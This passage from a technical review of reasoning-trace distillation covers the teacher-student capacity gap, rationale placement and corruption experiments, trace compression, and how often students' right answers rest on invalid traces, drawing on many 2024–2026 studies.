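*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports the one result in the other direction. Rationales written to fit a teacher's answers, in the style of the student's own model family, beat the teacher's own traces by 3.7 and 7.1 points on two coding tests. But the result comes from one run per condition, and the paper promotes a service that writes such rationales.

### Can a small student learn from a strong teacher?

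A trace may be too hard for the student even if the teacher derived it honestly. This is the *capacity gap*, the idea that distillation works badly when the teacher is far more capable than the student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students of many sizes on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They compared short rationales from Qwen2.5-32B with long traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They also compared rationales from teachers with 3 billion and 72 billion weights. The table shows the students' average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

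| Qwen2.5 student (accuracy in %) | Short rationales | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Students with up to 3 billion weights did better with short rationales, and larger ones did better with long traces. The evidence about teacher size is weaker, because only the smallest student did clearly better with the 3B teacher, and the difference for the 1.5B student was less than a point.

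Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow long traces, because a 1.5B mathematical model showed a much smaller gap than a general one. This may help explain why DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which also started from a mathematical model, did so well with long traces. To address the problem, they mixed one part long traces with four parts short rationales, which brought the 3B student to 45.9%.

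In an April 2026 re-examination, Kajitsuka and colleagues accept that the gap exists but doubt that it should guide the choice of a teacher. Besides the missing comparison with the untrained student, they object that the earlier study kept only problems that both teachers had solved. This filtering isolates the quality of the rationales but discards the stronger teacher's extra solutions, which a developer would naturally use. They also report that a proposed remedy for the gap, apparently this mixture, owed most of its success to settings with fewer weight updates.

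They then trained students on all of each teacher's correct solutions to tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They counted a capacity gap when the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and its lead shrank or reversed as the students grew. When they compared teachers of 14 and 72 billion weights, they found this pattern on 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation helped. When they compared short and long rationales, they found it on only 2 of 10. The gap was therefore fairly common between teachers of different sizes, which fits poorly with their conclusion that it does not consistently dominate. But most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, and when they repeated four tasks three times, they found no stable gap.

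One teacher was much better than the other at two tasks, sorting words and closing brackets, and its students did at least as well as the other teacher's students at every size. The better teacher had also supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions. Its students' advantage largely disappeared when both teachers contributed solutions to the same questions, so the better teacher seems to have helped mainly by solving more questions.

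### Can the student finish what the teacher started?

Model size is a crude guide to whether a student can use a particular trace. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, propose a direct test called *prefix recovery*. They take a correct trace, show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of it, and let the student write four continuations from each point. The trace's recovery R is the share of these 12 attempts that end in the right answer:

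R = (1/12) × Σ_f Σ_k V(f, k)

Here f is the fraction shown, k runs from 1 to 4, and V is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If a student succeeds once from the first point, twice from the second and four times from the third, recovery is 7/12, or 58%.

On the same 1,000 traces, average recovery was 71.0% for a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion weights, 85.5% with 1.7 billion and 91.9% with 4 billion. Half of the traces were "fragile", meaning that the smallest student had little success with them beforehand. Recovery on these rose from 48.0% for the smallest student to 84.8% for the largest, while on the other half it was already 94.0% for the smallest. The smallest student's difficulties came early in the trace, as its recovery on the two halves differed by 65.7 points when it was given a quarter of the trace and by 23.4 points when it was given three quarters.

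The measure may help in choosing a training method. In one experiment, training with reverse KL beat ordinary training on the teacher's text by 15.8 points on fragile traces and by 8.8 on stable ones. *Beyond Imitation* also recommends rewriting fragile traces or breaking them into smaller steps, but its main experiments don't test this.

Recovery measures, to a large extent, how difficult the problem is. The untrained student's success and the length of the trace together explained 60% of the variation in recovery. A student that can solve a problem alone will also tend to finish any sensible trace for it. The test also fails to catch the traces that Lee and colleagues warn about, because a trace that states its answer in the first line would be very easy to finish.

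Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) ran a similar test of teachers in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models and gave progressively longer openings of these traces to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. A teacher's score is the small models' average accuracy across all the openings. The ranking was similar when they left out openings that already contained the answer. The table shows six of the teachers, ranked by usability (1 is the most usable) and by trace length (1 is the shortest).

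| Teacher | Its own accuracy (%) | Rank for usability | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 12 |

Across the paper's 12 models, accuracy had a modest negative correlation of −0.39 with the usability of the traces. The abstract states that traces from the highest-performing models rank lowest for usability, which is true of GPT-OSS-120B but not of Kimi-K2-Thinking or DeepSeek-R1, both among the four most accurate. Longer traces were generally more usable, probably because terse ones skip steps that a weak reader needs.

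Roytburg and colleagues did not train any students, so their result does not necessarily contradict the finding that small students learn better from short rationales. A small model that is given half of a long trace to read does not have to write that half, whereas a trained student has to write the whole trace.

### What to check before training

A developer can start by comparing the teacher with the untrained student on the same few-shot prompt. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest distilling only when the teacher leads by more than 30 points. On three tasks where the lead was 20 to 30 points, distillation did not reliably help, and none of their mathematics tests reached the threshold. Even a lead above 30 points does not guarantee that distillation will help. The developer can use the same trial to choose between teachers. One that solves at least 1.3 times as many questions as another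 is probably the better choice, although this figure comes from very few tasks.

A developer can next check whether the teacher saw the answers. If it did, the developer can have it write a small sample with and without them and compare the answer-first rates. Across eight models, this difference correlated at 0.96 with the accuracy that students later lost. Lee and colleagues used it to predict a loss of 17.4 points for an Nvidia model, and the actual loss was 17.6. Eight models are a small basis for a rule, and the researchers had to discard a ninth because both of its students broke down. The simplest precaution is to regenerate the rationales without the answers and drop the questions that the teacher can't solve. If those questions are essential, the prompt should at least tell the teacher to derive the answer before stating it.

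Prefix recovery, which gives the student the opening of a trace to continue, can show which traces in a sample a very small student cannot finish. The test should include attempts with none of the trace revealed, to distinguish the trace's help from the student's own ability, and should exclude openings that contain the answer.

None of these checks tests whether each step of a rationale is correct. This matters most when people will read the student's rationales or another model will train on them. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that distillation on medical questions improved a student's answers but made its written reasoning worse.

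## Which parts of a rationale does a student learn from?

In two detailed studies, researchers damaged the rationales that students train on, much as others had done with exemplars in a prompt. Their results seem to conflict. In the study that used short rationales for commonsense questions, students learned almost as much from scrambled words as from sentences, provided the words came after the answer. In the study that used long traces for competition mathematics, putting the steps out of order removed most of the benefit.

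### Rationales before and after the answer

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three students, none larger than about 2 billion weights, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, OpenBookQA (elementary science) has four, and QuaRel (comparisons of physical quantities) has two. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote a rationale for each question, given its correct answer. The rationales averaged 36 tokens. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, the rationale is that bodybuilders typically have more strength.

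They placed the rationale before or after the answer, with its words in order or shuffled.

| Accuracy (%) | No rationale | Rationale, then answer | Answer, then rationale | Shuffled rationale, then answer | Answer, then shuffled rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 34.6 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA, Phi-1.5 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.6 | 19.4 | 72.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 70.6 | 72.6 | 25.8 | 71.1 |
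| OpenBookQA, GPT-2 | 60.2 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 41.6 | 70.2 |
| OpenBookQA, Phi-1.5 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 72.5 | 38.8 | 69.5 |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma-2B | 58.2 | 65.9 | 68.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 |
| QuaRel, GPT-2 | 59.1 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 32.9 | 70.6 |
| QuaRel, Phi-1.5 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 45.3 | 81.0 |
| QuaRel, Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.9 | 78.2 | 20.5 | 76.5 |

Rationales helped in either position, and they helped more after the answer in all nine cases. A student trained this way can stop as soon as it has written the answer, so it gains accuracy without doing any written reasoning at test time. The training loss shows how this is possible:

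L_after = −log P_S(a | x) − log P_S(r | x, a)

The first term is the loss for plain distillation. The second trains the same weights to predict the rationale, and this evidently makes them better at predicting the answer too. Hsieh and colleagues' two-task method works the same way. Prompting, by contrast, leaves the weights fixed, and exemplars that gave the rationale after the answer did not improve LaMDA's performance on GSM8K.

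GPT-2 processes each token through a stack of layers, and Wadhwa and colleagues also used a probe to estimate what the model would write if it stopped at a given layer. They considered only questions that all three kinds of student got right. For 80% of these questions, the student trained with the rationale last gave the right answer a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. The student trained with the rationale first reached this point by layer 39, and the student trained without rationales by layer 44. The extra training text seems to have helped the student reach an answer with less computation.

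When the rationale came before the answer, shuffling it cut one student's accuracy on QuaRel from 67.2% to 34.6%. All three students scored below the 50% expected from random guessing between QuaRel's two options, probably because they often failed to give a valid answer. Something similar happened when the researchers replaced most of the rationale's words with a mask token, and students often wrote masks until they ran out of space. The drop shows that learning to write nonsense before an answer is harmful, but not that coherent reasoning added 33 points, since the same student scored 63.1% with no rationale.

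### Which words help

A student that writes a rationale first also gets more computation before it answers. To test whether this alone explains the gain, Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write a fixed number of filler tokens before the answer. Accuracy rose with up to about 11 fillers, then levelled off and eventually fell. It never matched the accuracy with real rationales. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the benefit of a rationale before the answer, but not all of it. It can't explain the benefit of a rationale after the answer, because that rationale adds no computation before the answer.

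They then tested how much of the rationale the student needs. They used integrated gradients to score each token by how much it contributed to GPT-2's answer, and kept the top 15. For the baseball question, this left roughly "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster". On QuaRel, they also paid crowd workers to choose up to 15 important words from each of about 2,000 rationales. As a further control, they used the 15 words most similar to the answer according to Word2Vec, an older program that represents words based on the words that appear near them.

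| Text after the answer (accuracy on QuaRel, %) | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 76.8 | 73.4 |
| Full rationale | 71.0 | 81.4 | 78.2 |
| 15 highest-scoring tokens | 71.3 | 82.7 | 79.0 |
| The same tokens, shuffled | 71.5 | 81.8 | 78.9 |
| Words chosen by people | 67.1 | 78.4 | 74.8 |
| 15 words similar to the answer | 59.9 | 75.5 | 72.1 |

Across all three datasets, the 15 tokens did better than the full rationale in seven of nine cases, mostly by small margins. Words that only resemble the answer gave almost no benefit, so the useful words seem to be those that connect the question to the answer. A student could learn from "strength", "throw" and "faster" which property of a bodybuilder matters here, even though the words are shuffled and make no argument.

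The words that crowd workers picked helped less, possibly because there were fewer of them. Their selections included only 59% of the tokens that the program had chosen. The paper doesn't directly test 15 random tokens, but its masking experiment comes close. Answer-first students still did better than students without rationales until roughly 60% of a rationale was masked, which leaves about 15 tokens. Random words from a rationale therefore seem to help somewhat, though less than well-chosen ones.

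### Damaging long reasoning traces

With long traces, the student has to write the reasoning before it can answer. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,618 correct traces for mathematics problems from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They trained a Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct student on these traces and on several damaged versions of them.

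Some changes affected the content of individual steps. The researchers replaced digits with random ones, removed sentences containing words such as "wait", or instead used the same number of traces with wrong final answers. Other changes affected the structure. A second model divided each trace into steps at every self-check, backtrack or change of direction. The researchers then shuffled steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from traces for other problems. The structural changes left intact the tidy write-up of the solution at the end of each trace.

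The average in the table also covers two further tests, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

| Training traces (accuracy in %) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Correct | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| All sentences with "wait" and similar words removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
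| All digits randomised | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| A third of steps shuffled | 85.6 | 33.3 | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 |

(The untrained student's average appears to be a mistake. Its four scores in the paper average 54.2, so complete shuffling left the student slightly better than before training, not slightly worse.)

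Students learned the style of the damaged traces well. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of the student's responses began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", which makes sense only after some earlier reasoning. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, the student used such words 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but it was no more accurate.

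Each version was trained only once, and the tests are small. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so three of them account for ten of the 13 points that the student trained on wrong-answer traces lost across the four tests. Removing 20% of the "wait" sentences gave an average of 62.3%, while removing 50% gave 65.9%, which is an obvious sign of noise. The differences of ten points or more are probably real, but those among the milder kinds of damage could easily be chance.

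### Does structure matter and content not?

The paper's first version had the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!" The version published in November 2025, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, dropped the subtitle and discusses randomising only up to 70% of the digits. The result for 100% is the clearest evidence against the subtitle, because numbers are content and a student that learned only from random numbers could hardly solve anything.

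The sudden drop between 70% and 100% makes sense if training averages out random errors. When a program replaces 70% of digits with random ones, a tenth of the replacements happen to match the original, so the right digit appears 37% of the time and each of the nine wrong digits only 7%. Over thousands of traces, the right digit is still the best prediction, and a student that writes its most probable digit will usually calculate correctly. When every digit is randomised, all ten are equally likely and the student has nothing to learn from. The experiment therefore shows that students tolerate a lot of random noise in the content, but it doesn't show that they can learn without the content.

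Wrong final answers are also a weak test, because a trace with a wrong answer may be almost entirely sound. If a solution to the carpet problem correctly multiplies 11 by 15 but then miscalculates 165 − 16 as 159, a filter on answers will reject it even though its method is right. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own larger experiment in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, then trained students on either the 22,222 correct solutions or the 25,778 incorrect ones. On mathematics tests, students trained on incorrect solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones. That ratio includes what the students could do before training, but the improvement from training was also 94.7% as large.

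The students evidently did not memorise the wrong answers. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 13.1% of the training problems before training. After training only on incorrect solutions to those problems, it solved 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct ones. Yu and colleagues also trained two larger models on problems that the models could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. They improved about as much as models trained on randomly chosen problems. The researchers conclude that distillation mainly teaches a student to organise its existing knowledge into sustained reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that exemplars tend to elicit reasoning rather than teach it. But most of the students were base models, which have had little or no training in how to lay out a solution, so almost any orderly solution might have helped them a great deal.

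Incorrect solutions can be useful when correct ones are scarce. Adding five incorrect solutions for each of 512 correct ones raised the average score of a student with 1.7 billion weights from 20.4% to 26.4%, although it also made the training set six times as large. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) also reports that students trained on unfiltered traces do better than those trained on correct ones alone. Conversely, Lee and colleagues found that answer-conditioned traces did serious harm even though all of them had correct answers. The correctness of the final answer is therefore a poor guide to how much a student can learn from the steps.

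The structural changes don't isolate structure either, because they also change content. Replacing steps can put part of a counting argument into a geometry problem, where each new step is sensible by itself but irrelevant to the question. Irrelevance is a fault of content, and irrelevant rationales were also among the most damaging in the prompting experiments. Deleting all the steps removes content too, leaving only the write-up at the end. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same student on ordinary short solutions, and its average over the four tests fell to about 44%, well below its starting point.

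Only shuffling changes the order of the steps without changing their content, and shuffling all of them did eliminate most of the gain. This is probably because the student has to write the trace itself. In a shuffled trace for the carpet problem, "165 − 16 = 149" may come before "11 × 15 = 165". A student trained on many such traces learns to write results before working out what they depend on, so at test time it has to guess them. A model that only reads a finished trace doesn't have this problem. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that reordering the lines of a given mathematical trace lowered models' scores by less than half a point when they extracted the answer from it, and removing every letter lowered them by 1.3 points.

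Partial shuffling does less damage. Shuffling a third of the steps lowered the student's average by four points relative to correct traces, while shuffling all of them lowered it by ten. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), students trained on traces with a tenth of the tokens shuffled kept nearly all their accuracy, although none of the traces they wrote passed a program's check. A more accurate slogan would be that students can tolerate scattered errors in a trace but need most of the steps to be relevant and in a usable order.

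### Shortening the traces

If part of a trace is unnecessary, removing it might save computation. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B. Two other models shortened the traces to an average of 8.6% to 21.0% of their original length, keeping the essential steps and the answer. The researchers trained students with 0.8 to 20 billion weights on the original and the compressed traces.

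The original traces gave the highest overall accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. Accuracy was about 2 to 8 points higher than with the better of the two compressed versions. But compression made training two to eight times as fast, and students trained on compressed traces wrote much shorter solutions.

For students of the Qwen teacher, the researchers also tried cutting each trace off at the length of its compressed version, or leaving the trace out. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. The overall figure includes further tests.

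| Training text (accuracy in %) | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Commonsense | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 94.3 | 94.5 | 75.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Compressed by Llama-3.3-70B | 90.4 | 92.8 | 71.5 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| Compressed by Ministral-3-14B | 88.9 | 93.2 | 69.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| Cut off at the Ministral length | 61.2 | 93.8 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Answer only | 31.9 | 91.1 | 65.3 | 79.8 | 78.1 |

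The overall scores do not show how much the results differed between subjects. In mathematics, students trained on complete but condensed traces scored 28 points higher than those trained on the opening of the original traces at the same length. In other subjects, the cut-off traces did slightly better. A cut-off mathematical trace usually stops before the answer, whereas the opening of a commonsense trace may already contain the relevant fact.

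Some students do worse after training on cut-off traces than after training on no traces at all. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.7% overall after the same kind of training on cut-off traces and 59.0% after training on answers alone. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a similar result for students that carry out tasks on websites. They completed 41.5% of tasks after training on full reasoning and 33.6% after training without it, but only 31.0% and 26.8% when each passage of reasoning was cut to 500 and 250 characters.

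The reason the compressed traces were worse than the originals is less clear. Griot and colleagues used gpt-oss-120B to compare the two, and it classified about 98% of the compressed versions as consistent with the original reasoning, so outright errors probably explain little of the loss. The student may have learned from the checks and abandoned attempts in the originals. But students also copy the length of their training traces. The 9B student's reasoning was typically about 4,200 characters long after training on the originals and 1,000 or less after training on compressed traces, so it had less space to work through problems at test time.

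Long outputs can also be a disadvantage. Llama-3.1-8B did better in mathematics after training on compressed traces from the Qwen teacher than after training on the original traces (58.1% compared with 45.8% in one case). When trained on the originals, it often reached the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

### Why answering first helps on some tasks and harms others

Wadhwa and colleagues' students did best when they gave the answer before the rationale, while Lee and colleagues found that traces with an early answer severely hurt a student's performance in mathematics. The table above suggests why both can be true. Training on answers alone cost the 9B student 5 points on commonsense questions and 62 points in mathematics. Without writing out any reasoning, the student could usually choose the right commonsense option but could rarely produce the result of a calculation.

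*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* gives more direct evidence from medical questions with four options. Before writing any rationale, the model already gave the option it would eventually choose an average probability of 0.75, or 0.64 after distillation. It had evidently made much of its decision by then. But after distillation, the probability of the eventual answer typically fell to 0.49 at some point during the reasoning, which led the researchers to reject the idea that the student simply picks an option and then justifies it.

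Writing a rationale before the answer gives the student more computation, but it also makes the answer depend on text that may contain mistakes. When a small student answers a commonsense question, the extra computation helps little and mistakes are common. Answering first keeps those mistakes from affecting the answer, and the student still benefits from having trained on the rationale. On an AIME problem, however, an answer-first student would have to complete a long chain of dependent steps before writing anything, so the benefit of writing the steps down far outweighs the risk of mistakes.

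An "early answer" also means something different in each study. In Wadhwa and colleagues' format, the answer comes before the rationale, so the student can stop after giving it. In Lee and colleagues' traces, the answer appears near the start of the reasoning. The student then builds a long trace around this guess and takes its final answer from that trace, so an early guess can spoil reasoning that might otherwise have reached the right answer.

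Wadhwa and colleagues' comparison has a related weakness, because their teacher had seen the answers. Its rationale for the baseball question begins "The answer is B because". A student trained to give this rationale before its answer would still state the answer before any reason. If many of the rationales begin this way, the experiment is weaker evidence about the value of reasoning before answering than it seems. Lee and colleagues found that such rationales did not clearly hurt performance on multiple-choice tests, so the effect may be small, but their student was much larger. Repeating the comparison with a teacher that had not seen the answers would settle the question.

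No published study seems to have trained students on multi-step mathematics with the whole rationale after the answer. The closest evidence comes from Hsieh and colleagues, whose smallest student did slightly better on the simple arithmetic problems in SVAMP when it answered immediately than when it wrote the rationale first. Whether the answer can come first therefore seems to depend on how many dependent steps a question needs, not on whether it involves numbers. A developer can test this for a given task by training one student on answers alone and another on full rationales. If the first is nearly as accurate as the second, putting the answer first is worth trying, but if it is much less accurate, the student needs to write out its steps before it answers.

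## When a student's answer is right, is its rationale right too?

Students can learn to answer well from text full of errors, so a right answer doesn't guarantee a right rationale. Finding out how often one is right and the other wrong requires checking every step. This is hard in ordinary prose, where a sentence can be vague or wrong only in context. Some researchers have therefore chosen tasks in which a program can compare each step with the problem. For the carpet problem, such a program would check that the student multiplied 11 by 15, wrote 165, and then subtracted the 16 square feet Jesse already has. It would score the final answer separately, giving one measure of trace validity and another of accuracy.

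### Three tasks with checkable steps

Three studies of this kind share a co-author, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, but they use very different tasks.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, used questions about a supplied text. One question asks who else employed Morus Hasratyan during a job at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. Of the ten facts in the text, the relevant one is that Hasratyan worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The researchers split the solution into two steps, in which the student first classifies the question (here as "during") and then copies out the relevant fact. A program can write correct traces from a template and later check both steps in the student's own traces.

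*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch, so they knew nothing about the task beforehand. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, and the teacher was A\*, a standard search program. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest total of distance travelled so far plus estimated distance to the goal. The trace records each cell that A\* adds to the list or finishes with, and the answer is the path. A checker replays the trace and rejects it if, for example, it enters a wall or leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

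*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* uses grade-school mathematics problems from a generator called iGSM. Each sentence defines one quantity, such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh, in terms of others, and the trace must calculate each necessary quantity before using it. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 22, so 21 + 18 = 16. The models had 124 million weights and trained from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. The checker tests whether each step uses the quantities it depends on, so it rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if the number happens to be right.

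### Right answers after invalid steps

On familiar problems, models trained only on correct traces usually produce valid traces when their answers are right. A model that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on mazes without loops solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of those solutions had a valid trace. In iGSM, only 0.5% of the right answers to 15-operation problems had an invalid trace.

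Right answers more often have invalid traces when problems are harder than any in the training set. In iGSM, the share of right answers with an invalid trace rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. In a maze experiment, the share of solutions with a valid trace fell from 87.9% in the familiar range to 51.8% on the hardest mazes.

At 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces that led to right answers had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantity in a step. In one trace, the model should have added 7 to the number of organs in an owl but added it to the number of cells instead. Both numbers were 0, so the answer was still right. Such coincidences are common in iGSM because anything multiplied by 0 is 0, and about one in seven problems has 0 as its answer. The figure of 31.6% is therefore probably higher than it would be with ordinary numbers.

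A right answer was weak evidence of a valid trace on these problems, even though the model answered correctly far more often after a valid trace than after an invalid one. The paper's counts for 23 operations imply that it answered correctly after 94% of its valid traces and 32% of its invalid ones.

Right answers were much less closely linked to right traces in question answering. On bAbI, a set of simple reading exercises, 71.5% of a student's responses had a wrong trace but a right answer, and only 22.6% had both right, although the student had trained on correct traces. But students trained on answers alone got more than 96% of these questions right, so a trace could contribute little to the answers.

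### Training on the wrong traces

If the content of a trace matters, training on incorrect traces should lower accuracy. Bhambri and colleagues made incorrect traces by choosing the wrong question type and the wrong fact but keeping the right answer. They compared students on CoTemp QA (questions about overlapping events, like the one about Hasratyan), MARCO (real search queries with long web passages) and bAbI.

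| Accuracy (%) | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

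Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven rows and lost in three. Answers alone beat correct traces in five, so the student didn't need a trace for most of these tasks. The experiment shows that correct traces don't always help, but it can't show much about tasks that require written steps. The incorrect traces may also have been a poor contrast on MARCO, where students trained on them picked the right passage more often than students trained on correct ones (52.5% compared with 40.6% for Qwen).

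The researchers also ran a chi-squared test, which compares how often right answers follow right and wrong traces with what we would expect if trace accuracy and answer accuracy were unrelated. A value above 3.84 would have indicated a connection. They got 0.34 for Qwen and 2.93 for Llama, and concluded that the two are independent. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to detect a connection doesn't prove there is none, and 2.93 isn't far below the threshold. They also report the test only for students trained on incorrect traces. We would least expect a connection in those students, because their training examples always paired a wrong trace with a right answer.

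The other two studies used a cleaner manipulation, giving each problem the trace of a different problem. The swapped traces have the right form but no connection to the question, and models trained on them never produced a valid trace. The table compares accuracy on mazes and on iGSM. "Caves" are mazes with open chambers and loops, and neither maze model was trained on them.

| Training problems | Test problems | Answers only (%) | Correct traces (%) | Swapped traces (%) |
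|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Mazes without loops | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Mazes with random walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Mazes with random walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| iGSM, up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 24.7 | 98.8 | 19.9 |
| iGSM, up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 18.0 | 83.3 | 16.5 |
| iGSM, up to 15 operations | 23 operations | 17.7 | 58.0 | 17.4 |

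In the mazes, unrelated traces worked about as well as correct ones or much better, and far better than no traces. In iGSM, they worked slightly worse than no traces, and on the harder problems the swapped-trace model scored about the same as always answering 0 (15%). It got 82% of all familiar iGSM problems right, but most of those were short, and it solved nearly all problems with up to four operations.

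### Why the mazes and the mathematics disagree

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* suggests that the two studies made problems unfamiliar in different ways. The new mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size, while the new mathematics problems needed more operations in sequence. A network can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before it writes a token, so a long calculation requires useful intermediate results to be written out. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that students did badly at competition mathematics after training on steps from other problems. Valmeekam and colleagues tested harder mazes only with a model trained on correct traces. Testing a swapped-trace model on those mazes would show whether this explanation is right.

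The form of the answer may matter too. A maze answer is a path, which the model writes one move at a time, so it can keep working while it answers, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number. In the maze study, any legal path to the goal also counted as correct, not just the shortest. Caves and mazes with random walls can have many such paths, and the swapped traces had their largest advantage there.

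Correct maze traces also seem to have been hard for the models to write. Across the five kinds of test maze, 31% to 36% of the traces from models trained on correct traces contained a formatting error, compared with 4% to 10% for models trained on swapped traces. Some models also kept writing until they ran out of space. Models trained on correct traces may have done worse partly because they failed to complete the traces, not because the content was useless.

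A mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than either alone. In a smaller experiment with mazes without loops, accuracy fell to about 60% when three quarters of the traces were swapped, then recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model might learn to rely on traces that are always relevant or to disregard traces that never are, but neither policy works consistently when the two are mixed. This doesn't explain why unrelated traces did so much better than no traces, and nobody has established the reason.

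The advantage of swapped traces also disappeared in a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 mazes without loops, with traces in plain English. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, scoring 99.3% against 76.6% on one kind with long corridors. Swapped traces did worse than answers alone on four of the five. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main experiment, but they look more like the iGSM results. Most students in practice start from a pretrained model, so this small experiment is probably the better guide to ordinary distillation.

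### Which traces people prefer to read

Bhambri and colleagues also asked whether the traces that train the best students are the ones people find clearest. They split 100 people into four groups and showed each group one kind of trace for five CoTemp questions: DeepSeek-R1's long traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or the correct two-step traces.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the two-step traces 4.86 and DeepSeek-R1's traces 3.31 for helping them understand the answer. They also found DeepSeek-R1's traces about twice as mentally demanding. Yet training on DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, while the two-step traces gave the lowest.

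These ratings measure plausibility and ease of reading. No group saw the incorrect two-step traces, which use the same short template, so the study doesn't show whether readers would have noticed that the question type and the fact were wrong.

### Better medical answers with more factual errors

Noticing errors matters most when people rely on the explanation, as in medicine. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* trained a student, Qwen3-8B, on rationales that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for medical exam questions. No program can check a medical argument, so the researchers used another language model, Kimi-K2.6, as a judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and one step of a rationale at a time, and labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain. The researchers told it to ignore tone and confidence.

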